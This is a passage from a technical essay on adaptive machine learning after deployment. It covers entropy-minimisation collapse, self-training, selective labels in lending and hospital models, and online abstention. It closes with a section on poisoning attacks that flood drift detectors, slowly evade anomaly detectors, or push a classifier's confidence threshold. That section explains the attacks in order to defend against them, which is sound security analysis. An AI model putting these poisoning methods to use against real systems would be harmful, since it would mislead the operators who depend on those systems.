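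1. A batch of 64 unlabelled images arrives, and the network rescales its internal signals using that batch's means and variances.
2. The network predicts probabilities for each image, and the program calculates their average entropy, which is high when the network is unsure.
3. The program changes the network slightly to reduce the entropy. It adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.
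4. The next batch starts from the adjusted network.

With two categories, let *p* be the probability of the first one, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its log-odds and *H* the entropy. Then

$$-\frac{dH}{dz}=p(1-p)\,z$$

The right side is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so each step pushes the model towards the answer it already prefers. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. A network can reach the minimum entropy, zero, by giving the same answer to every image with complete confidence.

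### Collapse over long streams

Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model. They built streams of 7.5 million photographs in which one kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, gradually changed into another. They set the corruption levels so that an unadapted network was about 34%, 17% or 2% accurate. The table gives average accuracy on these streams and on an earlier benchmark one-tenth as long.

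| Method | Shorter benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch means and variances only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy only on confident images that differ from earlier ones. It performed very well on the shorter benchmark but collapsed on the longer medium and hard streams. EATA adds a penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values. It was the only earlier method that updated parameters without collapsing on these streams, but with a different type of network it also scored below the unadapted model, at 38.5% against 42.0%.

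RDumb is ETA, except that it restores the original parameters every 1,000 batches, so errors can build up over at most 64,000 images. It beat all the more elaborate methods, which suggests that much of their apparent progress came from tests that were too short. Recalculating the means and variances for each batch also did well, since it doesn't carry errors from one batch to the next.

Later methods have not removed the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran several on the same benchmark. PALM, from 2025, scored 1.6%, 0.7% and 0.1%. REM, another method from 2025, was very accurate on the easy and medium streams with a newer type of network, but on the hard stream it scored 11.0%, below the unadapted network's 14.8%. The researchers also combined several additions with ROID, a method that repeatedly blends the adapted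 parameters with the original ones:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with COME (2025) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with triggered resets (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The triggered resets in the last row come from Lim and colleagues. A collapsing model gives the same few answers to almost every input, so their method measures how concentrated the predictions in each batch are and resets the model when concentration exceeds its moving average. It resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the excess is large. In a test on part of the benchmark, the full method reached 21.4% accuracy on the hard stream, compared with 17.2% when resets followed a fixed schedule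 and 16.0% when they covered the whole network.

The trigger needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a collapse from a real change in the mix of answers. Lim and colleagues argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one experiment more of them improved accuracy. They chose their settings on a small part of the hard benchmark, which may explain some of the large gain there.

### Frozen teachers

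Another common safeguard keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels each batch, and the student trains on those labels. After every step, the teacher's parameters move towards the student's, typically by 0.1% of the gap. At that rate, the original model's share in the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this safeguard only delays collapse, because the student's errors eventually reach the teacher.

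They compared the moving teacher with a frozen one, which never changes. In a simple version without other safeguards, the student learned to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of the images. Over one pass through a set of corruptions, accuracy was 27.3% with the moving teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one. Over 20 passes, it was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, while the unadapted model scored 18.0%. Across four published methods, five datasets and two batch sizes, accuracy was at least one point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with the moving teacher and in three with the frozen one.

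A frozen teacher can also limit useful adaptation. With the larger batches, the CoTTA method scored 52.8% over the 20 passes with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. An even slower teacher beat the frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100. The best speed therefore depends on how long the system will run, and an operator without labels has no reliable way to choose it.

These experiments mostly change how an image looks and leave the correct answer the same. Under concept drift, adaptation without labels would only make the document classifier more certain that warranty claims are complaints. The results also cover accuracy over all images, so they don't show what happens to the error rate above a confidence threshold. (An attacker can also choose inputs that steer the adaptation.)

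### Gradual self-training

Self-training in small steps can work under the right conditions. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to predict gender from American high-school portraits, using 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was right on 98% of other photographs from those years but only 75% of photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training instead on 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, in order of date, raised it to 84%.

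Each step works because the current model still labels most of the slightly changed cases correctly. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers that separate the categories with a margin of 1/*R*, the distance they aim to keep between the cases and the decision boundary. If no case in either category has to move further than ρ between steps, and ρ is smaller than the margin, then

$$L_{\text{new}}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}}+\alpha^*+\text{sampling error}$$

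The loss *L* counts wrong answers and also penalises right ones that are too close to the boundary, and α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can achieve on the new data. If cases move by up to half the margin, the factor in front of the old loss is 4. Ignoring the other terms, an initial loss of 1% could grow to 4% after one step and 64% after three. Even for tiny shifts the factor is 2. Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which the loss really does grow exponentially, so the guarantee is useful only for a very accurate starting model and few steps. (With a perfect start, perfectly separable categories and unlimited data, the error stays at zero.)

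The proof also assumes that the share of each category stays constant and that the inputs within each category move gradually. Ageing sensors might meet these conditions. A new type of form that makes up 1% of the mail this week and 2% next week does not meet them, because each new form is far from the old ones from the first day. Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from gradual self-training in experiments of that kind. The warranty claims also violate the conditions, since they jump from one category to another.

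Regularisation, which keeps the model's parameters small, is essential however much data there is. Without it, a model can minimise its loss on its own labels by multiplying all its outputs by a large number. This raises every confidence score without changing any answer, which is another case of circular calibration, caused here by training. On the portraits, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% without regularisation.

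### Filtered continuous training

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) tested self-training on two factory inspection systems, one for the printing on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. Both had become much less accurate in production. One filter removed predictions whose confidence was low after temperature scaling. A second compared each image's content and colours with those of the original training images and removed images that looked too different. The researchers then trained each model further on the remaining images, using its own predictions as labels.

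After drift, a much larger share of the labels that passed the confidence filter were wrong. In both systems, the error rate among these labels was about 4% on the original validation images. In production, it was 20% for the sticks and 32% for the bottles. The second filter reduced both figures to about 15%, but the two filters together discarded 41% of the stick images and 63% of the bottle images.

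The table gives the F1 scores.

| | Sticks, original data | Sticks, production | Bottles, original data | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Training on all predictions | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Training on filtered predictions | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

In production, filtering clearly beat training on everything, and it prevented serious damage to the bottle system. The gains didn't compromise results on the original data, according to the paper's abstract, but the stick system lost more than five points on that data. Neither system recovered to the 90% that the engineers required on validation data before deployment.

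The evidence is also limited to one update per system and a few hundred production images. The production score covers all of those images, including the ones used in the update, though the update used the model's labels, not the true ones. Experts found that a damaged printer had smudged the sticks and that the bottles had a new kind of defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates wouldn't teach the model defects unlike those in its original data. Their method assumes that confident predictions on familiar-looking images are mostly right, which suits a change in lighting much better than a new defect.

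### Training on generated data

A related problem arises when models generate whole training examples, including the inputs. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is a legal claim, and a model generates 1,000 letters to train its successor. Even if each generated letter has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of being a legal claim, there is a 37% chance that the set contains none. If such a set replaces the old data, the successor may never generate a legal claim. Shumailov and colleagues described such losses as model collapse in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their distinction between early collapse, in which rare cases disappear, and late collapse, in which the outputs lose most of their variety.

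The risk of model collapse depends heavily on whether new data replace the old or add to them. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that keeping earlier data can stabilise the final model's error. Researchers now generally expect collapse when synthetic data replace real data entirely, but they disagree about mixtures. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is over how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data, so a model can meet this definition even if its error remains stable.

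Zhang and Chen's own study is closer to pseudo-labelling, because only the labels are synthetic. They examine systems that first choose which variables to use, then fit a model to them. In their theoretical model, each generation learns from fewer examples than there are variables, then labels new inputs for the next generation. If the variables are uncorrelated and there are half as many examples as variables, each generation keeps on average half of the signal it receives, so about 3% of the original signal is left after five generations. The system may then discard relevant variables, and later training on the chosen variables can't recover the discarded ones. Keeping a fixed share of real labels reduces the damage. Accumulating data can prevent it, but only if the relevant variables still stand out in the pooled data.

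In all this work on generated data, the truth stays the same, so old real data remain correct, but after concept drift they may not. If the firm keeps all its old letters, it also keeps thousands of warranty claims labeled "complaint", and training on these keeps the model close to the old rule. Fresh human labels therefore matter more after drift than in the standard collapse experiments.

The firm can still limit the build-up of errors by starting each retraining from the same base model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) does this, training on all the verified labels collected so far. Pseudo-labels could then supplement human labels for kinds of letter whose correct category hasn't changed. To find out which kinds those are, the firm needs to audit a random sample of the documents that the system files on its own.

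## Learning only from the cases the system selected

Labels from people or later events avoid the circularity of pseudo-labels, but they can still mislead when the system's decisions determine which cases get them. Researchers call these selective labels. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a court, which learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. The document classifier has the same problem in reverse, because reviewers label only the documents it doesn't accept.

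### What each set of labels leaves out

After the shift, the classifier files 8,000 documents a day at a threshold of 0.90 and gets 560 of them wrong. It sends another 2,000 to reviewers, and its top answer is wrong for 640 of those. If the firm uses only the reviewers' labels, it measures an error rate of 32%, but the selective error rate, which covers the documents the classifier files itself, is 7%. The firm can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the two rates can change independently. They do so when the warranty claims change departments and the misfiled ones all score too high to reach reviewers.

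Suppose the firm is in the lender's position. Departments return every misfiled document, but documents below the threshold go to an outside office, and the firm never learns their correct categories. It can measure the selective error rate at its current threshold and at any higher one, but not at a lower one. If it raises the threshold to 0.97, it sees an error rate of 2%. If it assumed the same rate at 0.90, its estimate would be five percentage points too low.

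| Labels come from | Error rate at the current threshold | Evidence for raising the threshold | Evidence for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases only | Correct | Yes | None |
| Reviewed cases only | Unknown | None | Partial |

### Thresholds that get stuck

Suppose an advertising campaign caused the shift, and the error rate at 0.90 returns to 2% when the campaign ends. A firm that uses a threshold of 0.97 and has labels only for accepted documents cannot detect this. Its latest evidence on documents scoring between 0.90 and 0.97 dates from the campaign, when 18% of them were wrong. The threshold therefore stays at 0.97, and 2,500 documents a day go to the outside office unnecessarily. Discarding old data, as ADWIN does, would leave the firm with no evidence about these documents.

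Chance alone can have the same effect. If a weekly check has a 5% probability of raising the threshold needlessly, the probability of at least one such rise in a year is 93%, and the firm never collects the evidence that would reverse it.

When the firm has only reviewers' labels, the threshold tends to get stuck at a low level. If the model does well on documents just below the threshold, the firm has a reason to lower it. After that, the firm has no labels from above the threshold with which to find out that lowering it was a mistake.

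Selective labels can also distort decisions that don't involve a threshold. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 analysis of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. In that analysis, a model that learns only from the crimes police discover eventually sends all the patrols to one of two areas, even if their crime rates differ only slightly.

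### When the action changes the outcome

In medicine, a prediction can change what happens to the patient, whereas a letter's correct category doesn't depend on where the classifier files it. Suppose a hospital model warns doctors when it estimates the risk of kidney injury at 30% or more. One group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment halves it. Of 100 such patients, 20 are injured, 20 avoid injury because of the warning, and 60 would have been fine anyway. The hospital's records show 80 false alarms, although only 60 of the warnings were unnecessary.

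A program that resets the threshold to limit false alarms would now raise it. Retraining has a similar effect because the new model learns that these patients have a 20% risk and stops warning about them. They then go untreated, and their risk returns to 40%.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. For the retraining test, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and applied it to the next. They then changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if the warning had saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They set the threshold so that the model would catch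 90% of deaths, and measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm.

When 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Average specificity over all rounds was 0.60 when warnings had no effect on patients, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and 0.41 when half did. I.M. Matters (2023), reporting on the published version of the study, gives a relative loss in specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

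Oddly, saving 5% of these patients does a lot of damage, while saving ten times as many adds fairly little. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified as safe, to represent neglect by staff who relied on that classification. If a tenth of patients die, this changes about as many labels as saving 5% of the correctly flagged patients. The added deaths are also among patients with low scores, so the threshold must be much lower to catch 90% of recorded deaths. Some of the reported loss therefore probably comes from neglect rather than from successful warnings.

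One model can also spoil the training data for another. In another simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury and later trained one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, the data no longer included 185 of those deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

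Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies: recording whether staff had acted on a prediction, and leaving out the patients for whom they had. In the retraining test, these largely restored one measure of ranking but not specificity. Leaving out treated patients also creates a new selection problem, because it removes many of those at highest risk.

### False alarms that come true

Adam and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The false alarm then looks like a correct prediction in the record.

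They simulated this on 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10% of patients died. Each false alarm was recorded as a death with a set probability, which represented the doctors' trust in the model. After every update, a program reset the threshold to hold the false-alarm rate at its original level of 20%. The rate on held-back patients with true labels kept rising because the program counted false alarms recorded as deaths as correct predictions. The AUC stayed stable, so a threshold that restored the 20% rate still existed, but the program couldn't find it with these labels. Leaving the threshold fixed gave worse results than resetting it.

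Retraining on only the most recent year of data worked best in an earlier study, after a hospital changed its record system, but here it was among the worst options. Retraining on all the data limited the rise in false alarms because the original labels were still correct. A short window helps with ordinary drift, but it gives more weight to labels that the model has altered.

Full trust is an extreme assumption because it means that every patient the model wrongly predicts will die does die. Adam and colleagues found a much smaller effect when doctors were more sceptical. The direction of the error also depends on what staff do after a warning. A correct warning looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the death, while a false warning looks correct if the patient dies because staff withheld treatment. A hospital therefore needs to know how staff responded to each warning before it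 can use the outcome to set a threshold.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues combine selective labels with performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they predict. In their setting, a lender deploys a model, applicants' circumstances change in response, and the lender accepts everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The lender then retrains the model, having seen every applicant's features but only the accepted applicants' repayments. If the lender had all the labels, repeated retraining would converge, under certain smoothness conditions, to a stable model, one that stays the same when retrained on the data that results from its use.

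A small counterexample shows how badly retraining on accepted applicants alone can go, even if the population doesn't react at all:

1. There are two types of applicant, with *x* = −1 (90% of them) and *x* = 1 (10%). All of them would repay.
2. The model's score is θ*x*, where θ can be anything from 0 to a limit *B*, and its predicted probability of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The lender accepts scores of 0 or more.
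3. With all the labels, the best choice is θ = 0, which accepts everyone.
4. If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the 10% with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises their predicted probability as far as possible, by setting θ to *B*.

The retrained model is as far from the best one as the limits allow. With *B* = 5, it assigns a repayment probability of 0.7% to nine-tenths of the applicants, all of whom would repay. The example is contrived, since a model with a constant term could predict repayment for everyone, but it shows that no general guarantee is possible.

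The proposed remedy uses the true label for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's probability of repaying is between *l* and *u*. Write $\ell_1$ for the model's loss if the applicant would repay, $\ell_0$ for its loss if not, and Δ for $\ell_1-\ell_0$. The expected loss is $\ell_0+p\Delta$ for a repayment probability *p*, so its highest possible value is at either *l* or *u*. The method trains on a smooth upper bound for that value:

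$$\bar\ell=\ell_0+\ln\left(e^{l\Delta}+e^{u\Delta}\right)$$

The limits on a rejected applicant's repayment probability come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted earlier. If the probability can change by at most $L = 0.15$ per unit of distance between applicants, and an accepted applicant one unit away had a probability of 0.60, the rejected applicant's probability is between 0.45 and 0.75.

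This keeps the model near the stable one, though it doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. Retraining with full labels would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η < 1, and the missing labels add at most κ each time. The distance therefore ends up no greater than κ/(1 − η).

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable model than any other method that lacked the missing labels, and its loss nearly matched that of retraining with all the labels. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds instead of one barely changed the loss. Another method, which fills in the missing labels with the model's own estimates, also matched the loss with full labels when applicants reacted more strongly to the model, so being closer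 to the stable model doesn't always mean better predictions.

$L$ is hard to know because data on accepted applicants can't show how repayment behaves among people unlike them. The lender must either get an upper limit on $L$ from an expert or accept some applicants at random.

| Value of $L$ used (true value 0.15) | Loss after deployment | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.336 | 0.159 |
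| 0.15 | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 0.287, estimated from 2,000 random acceptances | 0.337 | 0.363 |

Even a poor estimate of $L$ hardly affected the loss in this simulation. But in the main experiments, an applicant with given features always had the same chance of repaying, so old outcomes remained valid evidence. After concept drift, old outcomes would no longer be valid evidence, and the limits could exclude the true probability. In an extra experiment, the model itself influenced repayment. The method again came closest to the stable model, but the simulation supplied the strength of that influence.

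### Abstaining with feedback on answers only

A threshold that moves after every outcome can get stuck at a level where the system no longer acts. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) avoid this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* by drawing the threshold at random for each case. Their system uses a language model to answer questions and receives a thumbs up or down for each answer, but it gets no feedback on correctness when it abstains.

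The program keeps a probability for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.95. If the program draws a threshold of 0.90, the system answers, and the feedback applies to every threshold up to 0.95, since all of them would have given the same answer. If it draws 0.97, the system abstains, as it would have at any threshold above 0.95. The program divides the resulting loss by the combined probability of all the thresholds that would have led to the same decision, then assigns the result to each of them. If thresholds up to 0.95 had a combined probability of 20%, their loss is multiplied by about five. A small constant in the divisor limits extreme weights. Thresholds with high losses then become less likely to be drawn.

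In simplified form, a right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs α, the target error rate. While the system abstains, high thresholds keep incurring that cost, so lower ones gradually regain probability and the system starts to answer again. The same costs give the guarantee. For *T* questions, of which the system answers *A* and gets *E* wrong, the total cost is

$$E+\alpha(T-A)=(E-\alpha A)+\alpha T$$

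A fixed threshold that always abstains has a total loss of α*T*. If the program's total loss is at most *R* more than that of the best fixed threshold, then *E* − α*A* is at most *R*, so the selective error rate is at most α + *R*/*A*. Lee and colleagues prove that *R* grows roughly with the square root of *T*. This holds even if an opponent chooses each question using the full history, as long as the opponent can't foresee the current random draw.

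The guarantee needs a lot of data to be useful. By the paper's formula, if the system answers 80% of 30,000 questions, its error rate is within about nine percentage points of the target with 95% probability. Getting within one point takes about 2.5 million questions.

Tests used streams of 60,000 questions that mixed an easier collection, TriviaQA, with a harder one, Natural Questions. The target error rate was 10%. Error rates were 7.0% to 8.4% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder collection and 11.1% to 13.8% when four-fifths did. Across all mixtures, the system was wrong on about 16% to 21% of the harder questions it answered and 5% to 7% of the easier ones. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream.

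The feedback in these tests came from another language model, which agreed with people on 92% of about 4,300 answers. The 8% disagreement is large relative to the 10% target error rate, so the true error rates are uncertain. In real use, many people never give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and if unhappy users respond more often than happy ones, the measured error rate will be too high.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream in which some cases come from one fixed distribution and an opponent inserts any number of others. The learner tries to make few mistakes while rarely abstaining on the ordinary cases, and it isn't penalized for abstaining on the inserted ones. In the censored version, it sees a label only when it predicts. Learning is still possible in this version if the opponent fixes the inserted cases in advance. For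 any chosen α from 0 to 1/3, in a stream of *T* cases, mistakes grow at most like $T^{3\alpha}$ and abstentions on ordinary cases at most like $T^{1-\alpha}$, apart from factors for the complexity of the problem and powers of log *T*. At α = 1/4, both bounds grow like $T^{3/4}$, so both kinds of error become rare as a share of a long stream.

For some problems, no learner can avoid the trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions. Over $T$ cases, for any α between 0 and 1, an opponent can force an average of at least $T^{\alpha}/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ needless abstentions. With a million cases and α = 1/2, that is an average of at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.

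The positive result assumes that a single labelling rule, from a class of limited complexity, stays correct throughout. It therefore doesn't cover concept drift, such as the warranty claims changing departments. The basic algorithm is also impractical because it combines a separate learner for every small subset of the stream and every possible labelling of that subset. The proof needs further conditions on the class of rules if the opponent reacts to the learner.

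### Random audits and weighting

A firm can avoid most of these difficulties by labelling a small random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no label. An audit of 1% of the 8,000 documents that the classifier files gives 80 labels a day, or 400 in five days. At an error rate of 7%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.07\times 0.93}{400}}\approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 percentage points either way.

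To combine audit labels with reviewers' labels, the firm weights each case by the inverse of its probability of getting a label. If $\pi_i$ is that probability, $o_i$ is 1 for cases that did get a label and 0 for others, and $e_i$ is 1 if the model's answer was wrong, the estimated selective error rate at a threshold τ is

$$\hat R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i (o_i/\pi_i)\,e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i (o_i/\pi_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

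With this formula, the firm can estimate the error rate at thresholds below the current one as well as above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.97, the advertising campaign is over, and reviewers handle everything below the threshold. In five days, they label 12,500 documents scoring between 0.90 and 0.97 and find that the model's answer was wrong for 500. The audit covers 275 of the 27,500 documents above 0.97 and finds three errors. Each audited document represents 100, so the estimated error rate at a threshold of 0.90 is

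$$\frac{500+3\times 100}{12{,}500+275\times 100}=2\%$$

Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 3.9% (503/12,775), and the firm would leave the threshold at 0.97. Three errors are still too few to certify the lower threshold. The upper bound on the error rate above 0.97 is 2.8%, which would bring the total to 3.2%. The firm needs a larger audit, and probably a threshold slightly above 0.90.

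Inverse-probability weights can correct a retraining set for selective labels, much as they correct for choosing hard cases, but only if low-scoring applicants have some chance of acceptance. Under a strict threshold, they have none. One of the rival methods in the lending simulation used these weights anyway, replacing the true chances of acceptance with the model's own repayment probabilities, and its results got steadily worse with retraining.

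### The price of acting at random

For the document firm, auditing takes little work and harms nobody, because a clerk only checks answers. It requires 80 reviews a day. If avoiding one error is worth ten reviews, recalibrating one day sooner after the shift is worth 2,000 reviews, as many as 25 days of audits require.

The lender has to grant loans that it expects to lose money on. In the lending simulation, the estimated limits on the average repayment probability of rejected applicants were about 16% and 24%. If a lender with similar applicants accepted 20 randomly chosen rejected applicants each month, about 16 would default. Defaults hurt borrowers too, and in the simulation, loans to people who were unlikely to repay lowered their credit scores. But a lender that never lends to a group cannot discover that its members would repay, as in the counterexample.

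As a compromise, the lender could accept, say, 10% of applicants just below the threshold and far fewer of those well below it, while recording each applicant's probability of acceptance. Loans near the threshold are less likely to fail, and they provide the evidence the lender needs to lower the threshold. The lender could also make the random loans small to limit the harm, though people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones.

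The choice is harder in medicine. Checking a random sample of outcomes doesn't show what would have happened without the warning, so the hospital would have to withhold some warnings at random to find out. In the kidney example, withholding 20 warnings a month would cause about four extra injuries. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics wouldn't accept random decisions anyway, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently.

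The objection to withholding warnings is strongest once doctors know that the warnings help. While the benefit is still uncertain, a trial with patients' consent and a rule for stopping early can be justified, as it is for a new drug. When the missing label is a diagnosis, the hospital can instead offer an extra test to a random sample of the patients whom the model rates as low-risk. This adds care, although tests have costs and risks. After a trial has shown that the warnings work, later records reflect patients' risk with treatment, so the hospital shouldn't count every warned patient who stays well as a false alarm.

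## Attacks that exploit automatic updates

An attacker can mislead a system on purpose, as selective labels do by accident, because anyone who writes to the firm affects the data that its classifier learns from. Attackers can only look for letters that a fixed classifier gets wrong, but if the system updates automatically, their letters can also change how it treats everyone else's. Researchers call this poisoning. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) note in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that attackers usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to add to it. For example, security companies collect malware for training from public repositories and from honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract attacks.

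### False alarms and slow changes

An attacker can set off a drift detector when customers' documents haven't changed. Suppose the attacker sends the firm 400 letters a day that the classifier misfiles with scores above 0.90. These letters make up less than 5% of accepted documents but raise the error rate from 2% to 6.7%, and the clerk's daily check of 150 documents then raises an alarm on 88% of days. If each alarm starts a retraining, the firm uses the equivalent of 40,000 reviews to fit the model to letters that no customer would write. A minimum wait between retrainings limits this waste, but the attacker can then trigger a retraining just before changing tactics, so that the system can't retrain when it needs to.

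Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe two other kinds of harm. Planted cases can slow adaptation by contradicting the real ones during a real drift, and they can use up labels because they look new and informative. They flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of cases in 12 data streams. With five existing detectors, including RDDM, accuracy was still acceptable at 10% but often fell close to guessing at higher shares. With their own detector, a small neural network that limits the influence of extreme cases, accuracy did not drop sharply even at 25%. But the flips were random, so the test measures resistance to noise better than resistance to a planned attack. Their summary measure is also hard to interpret, because they define it as the share of performance lost but treat the highest values as the best.

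Attackers can also change the data too slowly to trigger an alarm. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that relearned a computer network's normal traffic patterns every week. In the simulations, an attacker who planned to flood part of the network first added irregular traffic there, so that the detector learned to accept large swings. Adding 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week raised the detector's miss rate for later attacks from 4% to 24%. When the traffic instead grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested three poisoning schemes and developed a defence.

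Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast gradual poisoning can go. Their detector stores the average of *n* normal items and flags any new item that is further than a distance *r* from it. To get a particular malicious item accepted, the attacker sends items just inside the boundary on that side, and each one pulls the average a little closer. After *i* such items, the average has moved by *D* times the distance *r*, where

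$$D=\frac{i}{n}\ \text{ (fixed window)}\qquad D\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)\ \text{ (nothing discarded)}$$

With *n* = 1,000, an attacker needs 3,000 items to move the average by 3*r* if the detector uses a fixed window, and at least 19,000 if it never discards anything. Detectors need short windows to keep up with drift, but short windows are also the easiest to poison.

Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, each new item moves the average forward by ν/*n* on average, in units of *r*, while genuine items pull it back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The two effects balance at

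$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the average by only about 0.05*r*, however long the attack lasts. Getting an item accepted that starts at a distance of 1.5*r* would take a third of the data. These limits hold only if the genuine data stay centred where they began, which they don't in a system that needs to update because its data drift.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on real web requests. They trained the detector on 250 requests and let the attacker control all the new data. For each of 20 types of attack, the attacker needed to replace at most 35% of the training requests to get a malicious request accepted.

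### Pushing the threshold up or down

None of these experiments tested an attack on a confidence threshold that resets itself, but the running example shows how few documents one might need. After the shift, the firm certified a threshold of 0.98, which accepts 4,250 documents a day and leaves 5,750 for reviewers. If an attacker then sends 100 letters a day that the classifier misfiles with scores between 0.98 and 0.99, the error rate above 0.98 rises from 1.1% to 3.3%. At the next certification, the firm has to raise the threshold to 0.99. Reviewers then receive 7,100 documents a day, which is more than 13 extra reviews for each planted letter. If they can't handle the extra work, they'll either fall behind or make more mistakes.

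Pushing the threshold down takes many more letters. Under the online update with a 2% target, one error raises the threshold as much as 49 correct answers lower it. To offset 100 errors, an attacker would have to send 4,900 letters that the classifier files correctly. It would be much easier to have errors labeled as correct. If the firm learned of errors only from customers' complaints, for instance, an attacker could send letters that the classifier misfiles and not complain.

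Online guarantees on the average error rate can hold even if an attacker chooses the data, but they don't prevent the few errors that matter most to the attacker. If an attacker needs only five fraudulent claims to be accepted, the system can accept all five and still meet a 2% error target.

### Planting cases in the training set

Selecting hard cases gives planted letters far more influence on retraining than random selection would. The firm labels 400 accepted documents a day: the 250 least certain and 150 chosen at random. If an attacker sends 200 strange letters that score just above the threshold, all 200 will be among the 250. They are 2.4% of accepted documents but half of the new training cases. If all 400 were chosen at random, about ten would be planted letters.

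If the clerks label the planted letters correctly, the attacker has wasted half the day's labels and distorted the mix of training cases. Weighting each case by its selection probability brings the planted letters back to 2.4% of the total weight, but it doesn't recover the clerks' time. If the system uses pseudo-labels instead, it may also learn the wrong answers.

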